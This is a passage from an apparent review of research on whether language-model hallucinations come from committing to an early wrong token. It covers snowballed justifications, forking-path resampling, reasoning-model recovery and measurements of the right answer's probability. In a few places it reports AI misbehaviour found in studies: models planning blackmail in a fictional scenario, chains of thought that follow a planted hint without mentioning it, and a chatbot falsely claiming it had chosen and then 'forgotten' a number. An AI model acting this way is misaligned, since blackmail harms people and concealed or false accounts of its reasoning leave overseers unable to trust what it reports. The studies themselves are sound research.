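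Ortega and colleagues point out that more text of the same kind would not remove the delusion, even if the records contained every possible sequence, because the hidden information would still be missing. The delusion disappears when nothing relevant is hidden. If the user pastes in an encyclopedia entry that gives the birthplace as Lille, only one possibility remains before the model writes a word, so conditioning and intervening give the same result. The delusion also matters less when later text is informative, for example when the user replies with the right city.

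Ortega and his co-authors propose "counterfactual teaching" as a remedy for cases with hidden information. The model makes its own choice, and the training program then scores it on the probability it had given to the expert's choice. The next step continues from the model's choice, so the model learns to predict what an informed expert would do after both mistakes and correct choices. This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to any text the model produces. Recorded text cannot serve as this expert because it continues only from what the original writer wrote. They left training from recordings alone as an open problem.

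Douglas and colleagues found a way to do without the expert. In their example, a trader with private information buys before every rise and sells before every fall. A model trained on his trades, without that information, predicts a profit whether it buys or sells. Its own trades lose money half the time, and if developers retrain it on those trades and their results, it stops predicting a price rise just because it bought. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes such delusions in the limit, and small models playing simple games showed fewer of them after retraining. They suggest that training chatbots with human feedback has a similar effect.

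That suggestion is plausible only where the feedback exposes the error. If a person rates a fluent biography without checking the birthplace, the rating doesn't show that the model guessed it wrong. Ortega and his colleagues warn of a worse case, in which a model's text ends up on the web and in later training data. Retraining on such text would confirm the delusion, because the text doesn't mark which statements were guesses.

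### Unlucky draws and fitted text

People often treat two claims about commitment as one. The first is that random sampling can pick a false possibility. The second is that the model keeps its later text consistent with whatever it picked, true or false.

If sampling picks Nice, the draw was unlucky, because the model gave other cities a combined probability of 80%. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) calls the mistake of treating such an output as the model's preference "selection misattribution". If the model went on to write a paragraph about the beach at Nice, that paragraph would be fitted text. Greedy decoding eliminates unlucky draws, but in this example it writes "Lyon", which is also false, and "Rhône" then has the same 98% probability as before. Fitting happens under greedy decoding too, because it depends only on the model's output becoming part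 of its input.

Fitting later text to what was already sampled is often desirable. If sampling picks Lille, fitting helps the model write a correct paragraph about Lille. Without it, models would contradict themselves more often, as the small Llama model did when it named the Oder as Braunschweig's river and denied this in the same sentence.

A model can also commit before the token that gives its answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required several lines of text before a final "yes" or "no". They computed the probabilities of the two answers at every token. They counted the model as committed once its eventual answer had at least 88% of the two answers' combined probability and remained the more probable one until it appeared. On average, this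 happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer, depending on the version of the task. In eight cases, the model had committed early to a wrong answer.

A random draw at the verdict would have changed little in those eight cases. Zhang and his co-authors used greedy decoding throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether a different earlier token could have changed the outcome. The model could also work out each answer from the question, which it could not do for an obscure person's birthplace.

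### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the theory with the game of twenty questions. The chatbot is asked to think of an object, and the user tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot answers without choosing one. Each answer fits the earlier answers and rules out some objects. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits everything so far. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

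Shanahan and his co-authors describe the remaining objects as a "superposition" that sampling collapses, and the tree of possible continuations as a "multiverse", which users can browse with interfaces such as Loom. *Demystifying the oracle* compares the game to physicist John Wheeler's version, in which the answering players have not agreed on a word and only keep their answers consistent. The essay *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, however, expresses doubt that talk of simulation adds much to saying that a model predicts the next token of its training data.

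Shkolnikov proposes a stricter test, in which a model secretly chooses a number from 1 to 10. The program uses temperature 0 until the user asks for the number, then samples only the final reply. Every game reaches that question with identical text, so the model is in an identical state. If the final replies contain different numbers, the difference can only come from sampling that reply.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on a similar task. They asked each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number. Each conversation covered only one number, and each number was tested in 200 conversations. If a model had chosen a number and answered honestly, its rates of saying "yes" would add up to 1 across the ten numbers. For eleven models the total was below 0.05, because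 they said "no" to nearly everything. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this was probably a coincidence, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3.

The same researchers asked GPT-4o to think of an object and questioned it about properties such as size and weight. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. This is weaker evidence that the model hadn't chosen an object, because faulty comparisons must account for many of the contradictions. When the researchers told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games.

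A model could record its choice where the user can't see it, but *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all failed to keep a secret word. The paper also presents a proof that an agent which sees only the visible conversation cannot reliably hold a secret. The proof applies only to secrets chosen afresh in each game, because a program that always used the word "apple" could give consistent answers from the conversation alone. Agents that kept private notes could hold a fresh secret.

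*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) points out that "I have picked a number" is itself a confident false statement in such games. An assistant in that study once said it had "forgotten" its number, though it had never had one.

The analogy with factual questions is imperfect. The game has no right answer until the chatbot produces one, but the woman was born in Lille whatever the model writes. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish invented answers from those based on outdated or wrong information. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, for example, may name France, the 2018 winner, as the champion every time. The researchers suggest telling the two apart by regenerating the answer, since invented answers should vary widely and the others should not.

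### Exposure bias and compounding errors

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the concern about models continuing their own text to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and others on what researchers now call exposure bias. During training, a model always predicts the next token of a real text, even when its previous prediction was wrong. In use, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes that did not appear in its training text. This unfamiliar input alone may make its later predictions worse.

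Exposure bias and delusion call for different remedies. A model that imitated its training text perfectly would avoid exposure bias, because it would have no unfamiliar mistakes to continue from. Ortega and colleagues show that it would still be subject to delusion if the writers knew something that the text does not reveal. The delusion can start from a sentence such as "She was born in Lyon," which contains nothing unfamiliar to the model.

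The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a broader argument that long outputs must fail. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text irrecoverably off the correct path. The probability that n tokens are all correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves roughly every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and every 700 at 0.1%. The algebra is right, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

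Error rates clearly vary between tokens. "Lyon" is a much riskier token than the "in" before it. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore replace the formula with

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and of the rest. A 500-token answer with a uniform error rate of 1% would be correct less than 1% of the time. If it had ten key tokens with an error rate of 5% and the rest were safe, it would be correct about 60% of the time. Arbuzov and his co-authors assembled their case from other people's findings and have not measured these quantities together on one set of texts.

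The commitment theory contradicts the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a biography contains ten details that all depend on the birthplace, and each has a 30% chance of being true. If the errors were independent, all ten would be true about six times in a million. If the model fits every detail to the city it drew, all ten are true whenever it draws Lille, the correct city, which is 30% of the time, and all ten are false the rest of the time.

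Dependence can also increase errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each error raises the chance of another. The error rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the initial rate and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the rate reaches about 11% by step 50. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not fit it to data. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), how far errors spread depends on how strongly later tokens depend on earlier ones, which would make code more robust than poetry.

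In the basic loop, a model cannot remove a token it has already produced, but it can still correct an error in later text by writing, for example, "Correction: she was born in Lille". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot roll back an early mistake, which is true only of the tokens themselves. Miranda suggests an alternative to LeCun's formula in which text can leave the correct path and return to it. If 1% of steps on the path leave it and 5% of steps off the path return, the text is on the path about 83% of the time in the long run, whereas LeCun's formula would give a probability approaching zero. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas on real systems but reports no results yet.

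There is some evidence that a model can change course. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a sentence saying that a model's second-choice action was correct was inserted into its reasoning. The sentence shifted the model's preferences towards that action, but the effect was weaker the further the reasoning had gone. This fits the commitment theory, since the model took the inserted sentence as evidence and became harder to redirect as its own text accumulated. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which models carry early deviations forward without strongly amplifying or correcting them.

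### What the theory predicts

A researcher can restart a false answer both just before the city it names and just after. The commitment theory predicts that restarts from before the city will vary between Lyon, Lille and Nice, while restarts from after "Lyon" will nearly all produce details that fit Lyon. If the researcher replaces "Lyon" with "Lille", the details should change to match. The account based on unseen facts also predicts variation before the city, but makes no prediction about the details. If the cause is failed recall, Lyon should keep coming back even when the restart comes before the city. If the cause is rewarded guessing, the model should name some city instead of abstaining.

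Suppose sampling picked Nice, and the model went on to describe a childhood by the Mediterranean. In a new conversation, the same model should assign a probability of only about 20% to a birth in Nice. A higher probability in the first conversation would point to commitment, since a wrongly stored fact should have about the same probability in both. Researchers call it snowballing when an early error leads to further false claims in this way.

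Matching details alone would not prove that a model has the delusion, because any competent writer keeps a story consistent. A better test compares what the model writes after its own guess with what it writes after the same words from a reliable source. A hedge or correction would be more likely after the guess if the model treated it as an intervention, but equally likely in both cases if the model had the delusion. Training the model on its own outputs, with feedback on which were false, should widen that difference even if the model learns no new birthplaces.

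The theory starts from the 50–30–20 split and cannot explain why Lyon had a higher probability than Lille. An unlucky draw also cannot explain the recurring high-certainty errors that Simhi and her colleagues found, though a model could still add false details to fit those errors.

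## Experiments on whether an early wrong word causes later falsehoods

Researchers have tested the commitment theory's predictions by asking models about their own justifications in new conversations and by restarting texts from different points.

### The snowballing study

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a passenger could get from one city to another. The researchers expected that a model could not work out these answers within a single token, but ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT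 was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%.

A wrong answer always came with a justification. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 said that it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.) In a new conversation, the researchers asked whether 9,677 is divisible by 13, and GPT-4 correctly said no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

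Zhang and colleagues call such a claim a snowballed hallucination. It is what the commitment theory calls fitted text. The researchers used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the error. Missing knowledge is also an unlikely cause, since the same model gave the right answer about the same factor in a new conversation.

However, all the questions in a set had the same right answer, because every number was prime and no such senator or route existed. A model that tended to answer "No" would therefore get nearly every prime wrong. GPT-4 may have had this tendency, since it got 494 of the 500 primes wrong when the researchers repeated the test in March 2024. The right reply to the follow-up questions was also usually "No", which could inflate the share of errors that the models seemed to identify. The researchers did not test whether replacing an opening "No" with "Yes" changed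 the justification.

Asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 to think step by step, which puts the reasoning before the answer, greatly reduced their errors. They answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But errors within the reasoning still led to further errors. In one case ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when only two did, and then discussed taking the third, although it identified that flight as nonexistent in a separate conversation. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim.

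The conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), added the open model Llama-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94% of its own false justifications. Step-by-step prompting had mixed results with this model. It worked poorly for ChatGPT and GPT-4 when the researchers combined three questions into one, for example asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. Both models answered these combined questions wrongly more than half the time, and over 65% of those errors snowballed. The researchers found that the models had again committed to an answer too early.

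Changing the decoding rule had little effect on the share of wrong answers:

| Decoding rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.1% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 58.5% | 82.5% | 70.7% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 58.5% | 81.7% | 67.3% |
| Beam search | not tested | not tested | 66.7% |

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once (ten in this test) and favours those with the highest overall probability. It cut Llama's errors on primes from 50% to 35% but raised its errors on senators from 53% to 73%. The small effect of temperature is unsurprising, because both settings were below 1. If "No" already has a probability near 100%, sampling will almost always choose it.

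### False claims in long answers

Unlike a yes-or-no question, a biography doesn't require an early verdict. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to check each claim. Claims were more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the chance of a false claim rose from 74% after a true claim to about 80% after a false one, a factor of 1.08. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 29% to about 50%, a factor of 1.71.

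The paper's title refers to this growing factor, but the larger model made fewer false claims in both situations. On one set of prompts, the web search supported 37% of the claims from the smallest Qwen3 model and 75% of those from the 32-billion-parameter model.

Two false claims in a row may concern the same obscure part of a subject, so the first may not have caused the second. Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both true and false claims, which reduces the effect of hard subjects but not of hard passages within an answer. He therefore also tested an intervention, in which a stronger model scored each candidate token alongside the model writing the answer. After a first falsehood, the program lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models' disagreement was far from its average. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. When the program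 intervened only between the end of one false claim and the start of the next, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims.

So a first falsehood does not make the next one unavoidable. But the first falsehood stayed in the text throughout, so the intervention can't show what the model would have written without it. The program also used the stronger model's knowledge, and Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper bound, not a usable method.

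His measurements of uncertainty fit the commitment theory well. The spread of the next-token distribution jumped at the start of the first false claim and fell by half within one token. The invented biography has the same pattern, with an uncertain "Lyon" followed by a nearly certain "Rhône".

A rise in errors over the course of an answer is weaker evidence. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model describe images and divided each description into three parts. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 1.4% in the first part to 6.6% in the last. Early errors may have led to later ones, but the model may also have named the obvious objects first and then guessed at the rest.

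### Restarting a text from every position

To find out whether one word changes the outcome, researchers have to replace that word and leave everything before it the same. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for whole texts with a procedure they call Forking Paths Analysis:

1. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding, and the program records the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
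2. At every position, the program restarts the text with each token that had a probability of at least 5% there. The model finishes each restarted text 30 times.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from every finished text.
4. The program combines these answers into one distribution for each position and plots the distributions from the beginning of the text to the end.

The distribution of final answers at position t is

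oₜ = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × oₜ,w

where w is a possible token at that position and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers when the text continues from w.

In the Lille example, the plot would show 50% Lyon, 30% Lille and 20% Nice at every position up to the city name. If the original text contained "Lyon", the plot would show 100% Lyon from the next position onward. A forking token is one whose choice sharply changes the likely final answer, as the city name does here.

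The researchers applied the procedure to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, mostly with 30 questions each. A statistical test looked for abrupt changes in each plot:

| Task | Texts with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that require linking several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems (AQuA) | 30% |
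| Maths problems with open answers (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Coin-flip puzzles | 0% |

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer in continuations from the early part of the text. Then the model wrote "Mia", and from there nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The original text went on to place her in a film she did not appear in. When the program replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the final answers changed completely. Greedy decoding had produced the original text, so "Mia" was the most probable token at that point, even though Tunney had been the most common final answer until then.

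In a physics question, the model wrote an equation whose solution is 8.9 m/s², the right answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. These probabilities are close to those of Lyon and Lille, but here the model's previous sentence contained the information it needed.

Some forks occurred at tokens with no obvious connection to the answer. In a maths problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by", and both answers were wrong.

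Every restart at a given position begins with the same text, so a reliable difference in the final answers must come from the replaced token and what the model writes after it. This supports the claim that early tokens can change outcomes, but it does not explain why GPT-3.5 favoured "Mia". The model may have stored a wrong date for Mia Sara, for example, or failed to recall Robin Tunney's. To distinguish between such causes, researchers have to look inside the model with methods such as activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another.

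The shares in the table also don't measure how often forking causes falsehoods in ordinary use. The questions came from benchmarks, the prompts included instructions to reason step by step, and changes counted regardless of whether they led towards the truth, away from it or from one error to another.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely ordinary sampling is to produce a whole text without drawing a token that sharply changes the distribution of final answers. For most texts the chance was below 20%, because small risks at single tokens add up over a long text, as they do in LeCun's formula. However, the estimate may exaggerate the danger, because they weighted each continuation by its probability even though sampling already favours probable continuations. A few of the 30 continuations may therefore have dominated the results.

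### Telling forks from noise

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true share of an answer is q and the program samples S continuations, the standard error of the estimate is

√(q(1 − q)/S)

If an answer's true share is 50%, the standard error of its estimated share is about 9 percentage points with 30 continuations, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. Many of the small jumps in a plot could therefore be noise.

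Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forking Fast* with 1.77 billion tokens of text. They sampled 200 continuations per branch on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 per branch on two of those questions. The noise shrank in proportion to 1/√S, as the formula predicts. Most of each plot became flat or drifted slowly, but sharp forks remained between these stretches. The 2024 paper had described GPT-3.5's changes as rather chaotic, but the larger samples suggest that most tokens hardly affect the answer and a few affect it greatly.

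The original method used about a million tokens to analyse one text. *Forking Fast* uses fewer tokens, with a program that first locates the forks and then pools neighbouring measurements between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, pooling improved the estimates as much as collecting 3.3 times as many continuations would have. But pooling gave slightly worse estimates than the raw data around the largest forks, which matter most to the commitment theory. At these forks, the distribution shifted by more than 20 percentage points from one measured position to the next.

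The study covered only two 8-billion-parameter models, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason. For the reasoning model, the researchers restarted the text at every sentence instead of every token. They did not test larger models, long texts or questions without fixed options.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they don't have to open with a verdict. Researchers don't seem to have rerun the three snowballing question sets on these models. Related experiments suggest that early errors still affect what these models write, but that the models correct more of them.

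*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) resampled a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning 100 times from each sentence. This model was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first arrived at 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model began to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. The model later calculated 19, flagged the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic and explained the mistake.

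The early "20" influenced the text but did not determine its outcome. Bogdan and colleagues found that, across 20 chains of thought, sentences that made a plan or questioned an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that did calculations. But they chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so they were bound to find chains that could end in either a right or a wrong answer.

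Replacing one sentence can make it look less important than it is, because the model may write the same thing a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the text. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which reasoning models could blackmail someone. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail tended to reappear, but keeping them out had a large effect.

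The researchers also inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt, to see whether they would deter the model. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on the final decision, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences the model produced itself at that point had much larger effects. Experiments that insert someone else's error into a model's text may therefore underestimate the influence of the model's own errors.

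In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted wrong solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into the reasoning of five larger models, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the wrong solution helped a lot, but the models still did far worse than when they solved the problems from scratch. In another test, the inserted reasoning dealt with an entirely different question. The models could usually tell that it was irrelevant when asked, but they tended to continue with it when it appeared in their own reasoning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed a similar gap when they rejected their own justifications in new conversations. The wrong solutions fit this pattern less well, because the models often failed to recognize them as wrong even when asked.

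*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that reasoning can remove the effect. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. As that share rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that were nearly perfect when all the earlier replies were correct. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier reply was wrong.

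Sinha and colleagues noticed that the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the conversation also reduced the effect in models without reasoning. Starting fresh may therefore explain the result just as well as skill at spotting errors. Sinha and colleagues planted errors only in earlier replies, and Yang's results show that an error inside the current chain of thought is harder for a model to recover from.

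Other tests show how errors in a conversation affect a model that did not make them. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers earlier in the conversation. When they chose wrongly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time. Chance accounts for part of this. On a question with four options, a model picking at random among the wrong ones would match a single planted error a third of the time, and one of two different errors two-thirds of the time. The models also became more certain after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

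*PHRBench* (2026) put false scientific premises into the prompts of 18 models. Their accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average than with true premises, and GPT-5.2's was 16.9 points lower. The models seldom both corrected the premise and reached the right answer. Because the false premises came from the prompt rather than the models' own output, this is only indirect evidence that a model's early errors cause later ones.

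*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct errors as well as to make them, so a fair test must count both. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared how often models recovered after a detected failure in their reasoning. On some benchmarks, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. But reasoning models recovered only 23% of the time on a set of visual puzzles, and they recovered less often than the ordinary models on the logic benchmark LogiQA2.

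A reasoning model can also reach a false answer without one decisive step. Macar and his co-authors gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. They studied 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model chose the wrong answer more often as they copied more of the chain, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so it had fewer points at which such models tend to reconsider.

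## Measurements of what the model held when it answered wrongly

Restarting a text can show that one token changed the answer, but not whether the model had the right answer available at that point. To find out, researchers have looked for the right answer in models' probabilities and internal values, and have asked about the same fact in several ways.

### The probability of the right answer

If a model never learned a fact, the right answer should have a low probability when the model gets the question wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, checked this in 18 Qwen and Llama models of 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the probability of the right answer at the step where the model began to name its own:

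P_mass(t; c) = Σ_{v ∈ S_c} p(v | question, tokens before t)

Here c is the right answer, t is the step, and S_c is the set of tokens that can begin an accepted name for c. The measure resembles the probability of an answer group, but it covers only the first token of each name.

In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin it had a total probability of 0.501, with 0.244 on "Saint", 0.131 on "C", 0.115 on "St", and the rest presumably on other spellings. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so it chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312, although the right answer was more probable overall.

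Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2. (The commitment theory is mainly about what a model writes after choosing an answer, whereas this term refers to the choice itself.) Each model answered 3,000 short trivia questions with greedy decoding, so random draws played no part. The instruction-tuned models included these:

| Model | Errors | Commitment failures, as a share of errors | Errors where the first token was also wrong |
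|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The last column counts only commitment failures. The larger models made fewer errors, but more of those errors were commitment failures. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often answer wrongly when they hold the correct answer.

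The measure doesn't support that conclusion well. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer and the error came later. For example, the model wrote "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that "Adam Smith" was a likely answer. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answered wrongly in 31% of cases where the right answer's first tokens had a combined probability of 80% or more. These wrong answers make up 262 of its 667 commitment failures, and nearly all of them must have begun correctly, because a wrong first token could hardly have been chosen.

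Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. Responses were graded by whether they contained a name from a list of accepted ones, so a right answer worded differently would count as wrong. Yeom and colleagues also give "George Washington Carver" as a wrong answer where the right one was George Washington, but their text matching should have accepted it because it contains the accepted name.

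The cases in the last column, which Yeom and colleagues call selection failures, are better evidence, but they are only about 3% to 10% of errors. The Saint Basil's example suggests that the right answer loses because its probability is split between spellings. To test this, Yeom and colleagues compared selection failures with correct answers for which P_mass was also at least 0.2. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most probable right token averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. They describe the two groups as having the same amount of probability on the right answer, but their appendix gives average totals of about 0.26 and 0.79. In the failures, the right answer lost because it had less total probability, and nearly all of that was on one spelling.

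Part of the gap is also built into the comparison, because a right token cannot have a probability above 50% when a wrong token ranks first, but it can when the model answers correctly.

In more than half of the selection failures in every instruction-tuned model, the wrong token was more probable than all the right tokens together. Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different spellings before choosing would not correct those failures. When Yeom and colleagues tried this method, it corrected about 2% of all selection failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models and about 6% in their base versions. The Saint Basil's example is therefore unusual, at least among large chat models.

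Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning, but the largest base models have similar rates of commitment failure, at 42% for Qwen and 40% for Llama. Instruction tuning does seem to affect how sure the model is of the wrong token. Within selection failures, that token's average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models, but stayed near 0.30 in most base models. This fits other evidence that assistant training makes a model's outputs less varied.

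Under greedy decoding, the Lille example would also count as a commitment failure, since Lille's 30% is above the threshold. Yet the model narrowed the answer to three cities and gave the one to which it assigned the highest probability, which is not a malfunction. A larger model will have such partial knowledge about more questions, so the rise from 16% to 47% is compatible with statistical limits as well as failed recall. The rise does count against the simplest version of the missing-knowledge account, in which a wrong answer means the model had no trace of the right one.

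These results come from answers of one to three tokens. The paper gives conflicting figures for full sentences. The main text reports that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the moment the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model named a wrong one, but an appendix on the same experiment reports an average near zero.

### Copying internal values between true and false runs

If a true and a false answer both have substantial probability, sampling should sometimes produce each. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were true and at least two were false. The model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with Naypyidaw three times and with Yangon, the former capital, 17 times.

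Only four of the 27 prompts asked for a plain fact like this. Twelve contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", and eight referred to invented things, such as the "Krasnov Effect". Two were calculations, and one involved a popular misconception. The 27 prompts therefore provide little evidence of how often one model gives both true and false answers to ordinary questions.

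Akarlar argues that the model commits to truth or falsehood at the first token. The next-token distributions of true and false runs were identical before that token and, in 23 of 25 prompts, differed sharply right after it. They had to be identical before it, because the same model reading the same prompt always computes the same distribution. The difference afterward is nearly as predictable, because the beginnings of "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon" need different endings. Two true answers with different opening words would diverge in the same way.

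The more informative experiment used activation patching. The model processes text in a series of 28 layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers for every token. Akarlar saved these numbers during true and false runs of the same prompt. During a new run, he replaced one token's numbers at one layer with those from the other kind of run and let the model continue. If the answer changes more often than it would otherwise, the copied numbers must contain something that affects whether the answer is true.

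| Numbers copied | Answer counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| From a true run into a false one | True | 33.3% at the best layer, 16.0% on average |
| From a true run of another prompt into a false run | True | 12.5% |
| From one false run into another | True | 12.5% |
| None (a new sample) | True | 10.4% |
| From a false run into a true one | False | 87.5% at the best layer, 68.5% on average |

Akarlar concludes that false answers are stable states that are easy to enter and hard to leave. But all the controls are for correcting false answers. A matched control for corrupting true ones would copy numbers into a true run from another true run or from an unrelated prompt, and count how often the answer became false anyway.

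That control matters because the model usually got these prompts wrong without any intervention. Only 10.4% of new samples were true, and the other 89.6% were false or too unclear to classify. If patching merely disturbed the run, so that the model in effect answered afresh, patched false runs would become true about 10% of the time and patched true runs would become false up to 90% of the time. False answers would then look more stable than true ones even if the copied numbers carried no information about truth. The averages across layers are not far from this pattern, with 16.0% of false runs becoming true and 68.5% of true runs becoming false.

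The samples are also small. Each layer's rate comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. The 33.3% rate represents eight successes and has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 53%. The 87.5% rate is the highest of 28 layers, and the same layer gave corruption rates of only 58% to 67% for single patches in two other tests. Some drop is likely whenever a researcher picks the best of many noisy results. Akarlar acknowledges that he did not correct for testing 28 layers and calls the best-layer figures exploratory.

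The correction rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when numbers from a run that answered correctly replaced the model's own at four successive tokens instead of one. Akarlar takes this as evidence that moving the model off a false answer requires sustained intervention. It could also mean that the numbers from four tokens contain more of the true answer than the numbers from one.

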